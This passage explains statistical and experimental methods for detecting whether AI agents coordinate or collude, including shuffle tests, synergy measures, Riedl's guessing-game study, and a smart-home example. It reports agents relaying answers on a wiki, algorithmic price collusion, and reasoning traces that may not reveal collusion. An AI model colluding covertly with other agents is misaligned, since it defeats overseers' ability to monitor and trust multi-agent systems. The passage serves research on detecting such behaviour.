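If the agents' choices still match after a channel is cut, they may be using another channel or none. Agents that rely on shared expectations have no channel to cut, so a researcher has to change what an agent believes about its partner, as Aharon and colleagues did by telling models either to pick an option or to coordinate.

Forcing a change in one agent's behavior, as economists did with price cuts, can show that it influences another agent. The timing has to be random, because otherwise the tariff might cause both the change and the response. The test doesn't show why the other agent responded, since the Q-learning sellers cut their prices even when a rival raised its own.

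Cross-play involves swapping the agents' partners. If their behavior no longer matches after the swap, the original pair probably relied on something particular to them, although the new partner may just be less capable. If it still matches, the cause could be a common habit or a widely known convention. Agents from different makers aren't necessarily independent, so it helps to include a simple program that follows only the tariff.

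Shuffling requires only the agents' records, but it is easy to do badly. If Ana shuffles Ben's evenings across the whole log, the assistants match about 50% of the time, and the real 82% looks like strong evidence of coordination. If she shuffles expensive evenings only with other expensive evenings, and cheap with cheap, the shuffled records also match 82% of the time, so price accounts for all of the extra agreement. Shuffling within groups like this can account only for causes that somebody recorded.

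A mistake in preparing the records can also create a false result. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, studied logs from a small German wiki that thousands of agents, describing themselves as OpenAI models, had used as a message board. The first analysis tested whether pairs of edits made close together on the same page came from different agents more often than they would if the agents' names were shuffled. But the program had already discarded every pair made by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and no shuffle could exceed that. The test therefore gave a p-value of 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination but resulted from discarding those pairs.

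With that and other errors corrected, 88.6% of pairs came from different agents, significantly less than in the shuffled records. Agents tended to make several edits in a row on their own pages. But the shuffle test missed coordination that was obvious from the messages. Agents were openly relaying information to one another, and 31.6% of all edits contained the language they used to pass on answers and updates.

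### What two signals say together

Mutual information measures how much one thing helps to predict another, in bits. One bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. For X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log<sub>2</sub> [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The sum covers every combination of values of X and Y. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0.

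Some information appears only when two signals are combined. Many staircases have a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or".

| Bottom switch | Top switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Someone who sees only one switch still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the lamp is on, so either switch alone provides 0 bits of information about the lamp. Together the switches determine whether it is on, so they provide 1 bit. Information available only from the combination is called synergy.

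Two signals can also repeat each other. If both assistants always follow the tariff, either heater reveals whether electricity is expensive, and seeing the second heater adds nothing. Researchers call this redundancy. In general, the information that two signals provide about a target splits into four parts:

total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundancy + synergy

Either a common cause or a successful convention would produce high redundancy. Two scheduling agents that always choose the same hour are redundant whether or not they are coordinating. Synergy is more useful for detecting roles that complement each other.

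### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference) used synergy to study groups that could not exchange messages. Ten agents running GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the others' guesses or how many agents were playing.

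Identical agents get stuck in this game. If the target is 63 and all ten guess 6, the total is 60. If all ten then guess 7, it is 70. They can reach 63 only if they don't all guess the same number, for example if seven guess 6 and three guess 7.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told each agent to consider what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

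To measure synergy, Riedl calculated how much each pair of agents' current guesses jointly revealed about their next two guesses, beyond what either revealed alone. Riedl separately tested how well three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error, and checked whether members differed consistently in how high they guessed or how their guesses changed. The table adds results from a repeat with Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which the paper gives exact shares.

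| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three GPT-4.1 agents' guesses predict the next group error | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini groups with consistent differences between members | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini groups that found the number | 60% | 75% | 71% |

Personas made the differences between agents more stable. The instruction to think about others increased those differences and tied the agents' guesses more closely to the group's result, but it did not make GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Three agents also did not predict the next error better than the best pair among them, so the instruction seems to have aligned pairs rather than created a more complex division of labour. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success across the GPT-4.1 groups, but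 groups with more of both did better.

Thinking about the other agents could also backfire. When 8 had been too low and 9 too high, some agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, kept reconsidering their guess because they couldn't tell how the others' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if this happened.

### What the shuffles leave open

Riedl shuffled the records in two ways. The first swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the group's total but removes any lasting roles. If the measured synergy falls, it depended on which agent made which guess. The second moves short blocks of rounds, which keeps each guess with its agent but disrupts how guesses respond to earlier ones.

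Neither shuffle isolates the agents' influence on one another, because every agent receives the same "too high" or "too low" feedback, which is a common cause like the tariff in the flat. Riedl therefore also compared the groups with simple programs that each halve the range and are not designed to coordinate.

The choice of comparison changed the result. In the main analysis, Riedl sorted guesses into two categories, low and high. With three categories, the plain and persona groups showed significant pair synergy after a correction for trends over time, but the groups told to think about others did not. When Riedl subtracted the behaviour of the simple programs instead, only the groups told to think about others showed it. Another measure compared the whole group's predictability with that of its members. Only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant on this measure, fewer than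 the 5% expected by chance, and the evidence came from combining all the groups.

Short games make such estimates unstable, and about 23% of the games ended before the tenth round. The study also used only one type of game, and every group ran on copies of one model. Even a reliable synergy score wouldn't prove that agents were trying to cooperate, since the stair switches have a full bit of synergy.

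### Signals and listeners

A message can also carry information without affecting any agent that receives it. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's message is related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what its receiver does.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents to exchange messages before choosing moves in games whose scores changed every round. An agent's message helped predict its own next move, so the pair appeared to be communicating. But when the researchers replaced each received message with a random one during training, the relationship was just as strong. In the smallest games, it was 0.20 with either real or random messages. The messages and moves were related by accident because they came from the same layers of a neural network. When separate networks produced them, the figure fell to 0.03.

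Lowe and colleagues tested whether an agent's message affected its partner's choice by changing the message and keeping the rest of the situation the same. The choice hardly changed in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. In the flat, Ana's assistant might write "eco" in the calendar whenever it turns down the study heater. That entry carries information, but the household would have to add or remove it at random to find out whether Ben's assistant responds to it.

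What agents write about their own reasoning is not enough to show whether they are colluding, as Lee and Park (2026) argue in *Faithful yet Collusive*.

### Records for Ana and Ben's flat

To find out whether the two assistants coordinate or only follow the same tariff, the household would need these records:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Each command, with its time, sender, and the old and new settings | Finding out which assistant acted first |
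| What each assistant read before acting, including device states, messages and calendar entries | Checking whether it could have known about the other's action |
| Checks that led to no command | Counting the evenings when an assistant could have acted but didn't |
| Tariffs, weather, alerts and who was home, with the time each assistant received the information | Comparing evenings with similar conditions |
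| Instructions, default settings, models and software updates | Finding common origins and sudden changes |
| Changes residents made by hand | Separating people's actions from the assistants' |
| Times when an assistant was paused or offline | Seeing what the other does alone |

A device's own log won't be enough, because a Matter lamp, for example, doesn't report who switched it. The logs also need to use the same clock and the same device names. In the wiki data, Murtuza at first matched none of 5,217 deletions to a page's history because two files wrote page names differently. After the names were reconciled, 3,969 matched. Records this detailed would reveal when everyone is home, so the household might keep them only while it runs a test.

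With the logs alone, Ana could run a Granger test, which checks whether her assistant's past actions help predict what Ben's does next. Lee and Park point out that this test assumes no hidden common cause. They could record everything their simulated sellers saw, but in the flat, the electricity supplier might send both assistants an alert that neither logs.

A small experiment would be more convincing. Over 40 evenings when electricity is expensive, the household could pause Ana's assistant on 20 chosen at random. If Ben's assistant turns down the bedroom heater on 18 of the 20 evenings in each group, it is probably following the tariff. If it does so on 18 evenings when Ana's assistant is running but only 6 when Ana's is paused, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 4,000 such experiments.

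The household could then hide the study heater's state from Ben's assistant, and later the calendar, to find out which one it uses. The household should also pause Ben's assistant on some evenings. If Ana's assistant behaves the same on those evenings, Ben's is following it, and the two aren't adapting to each other.
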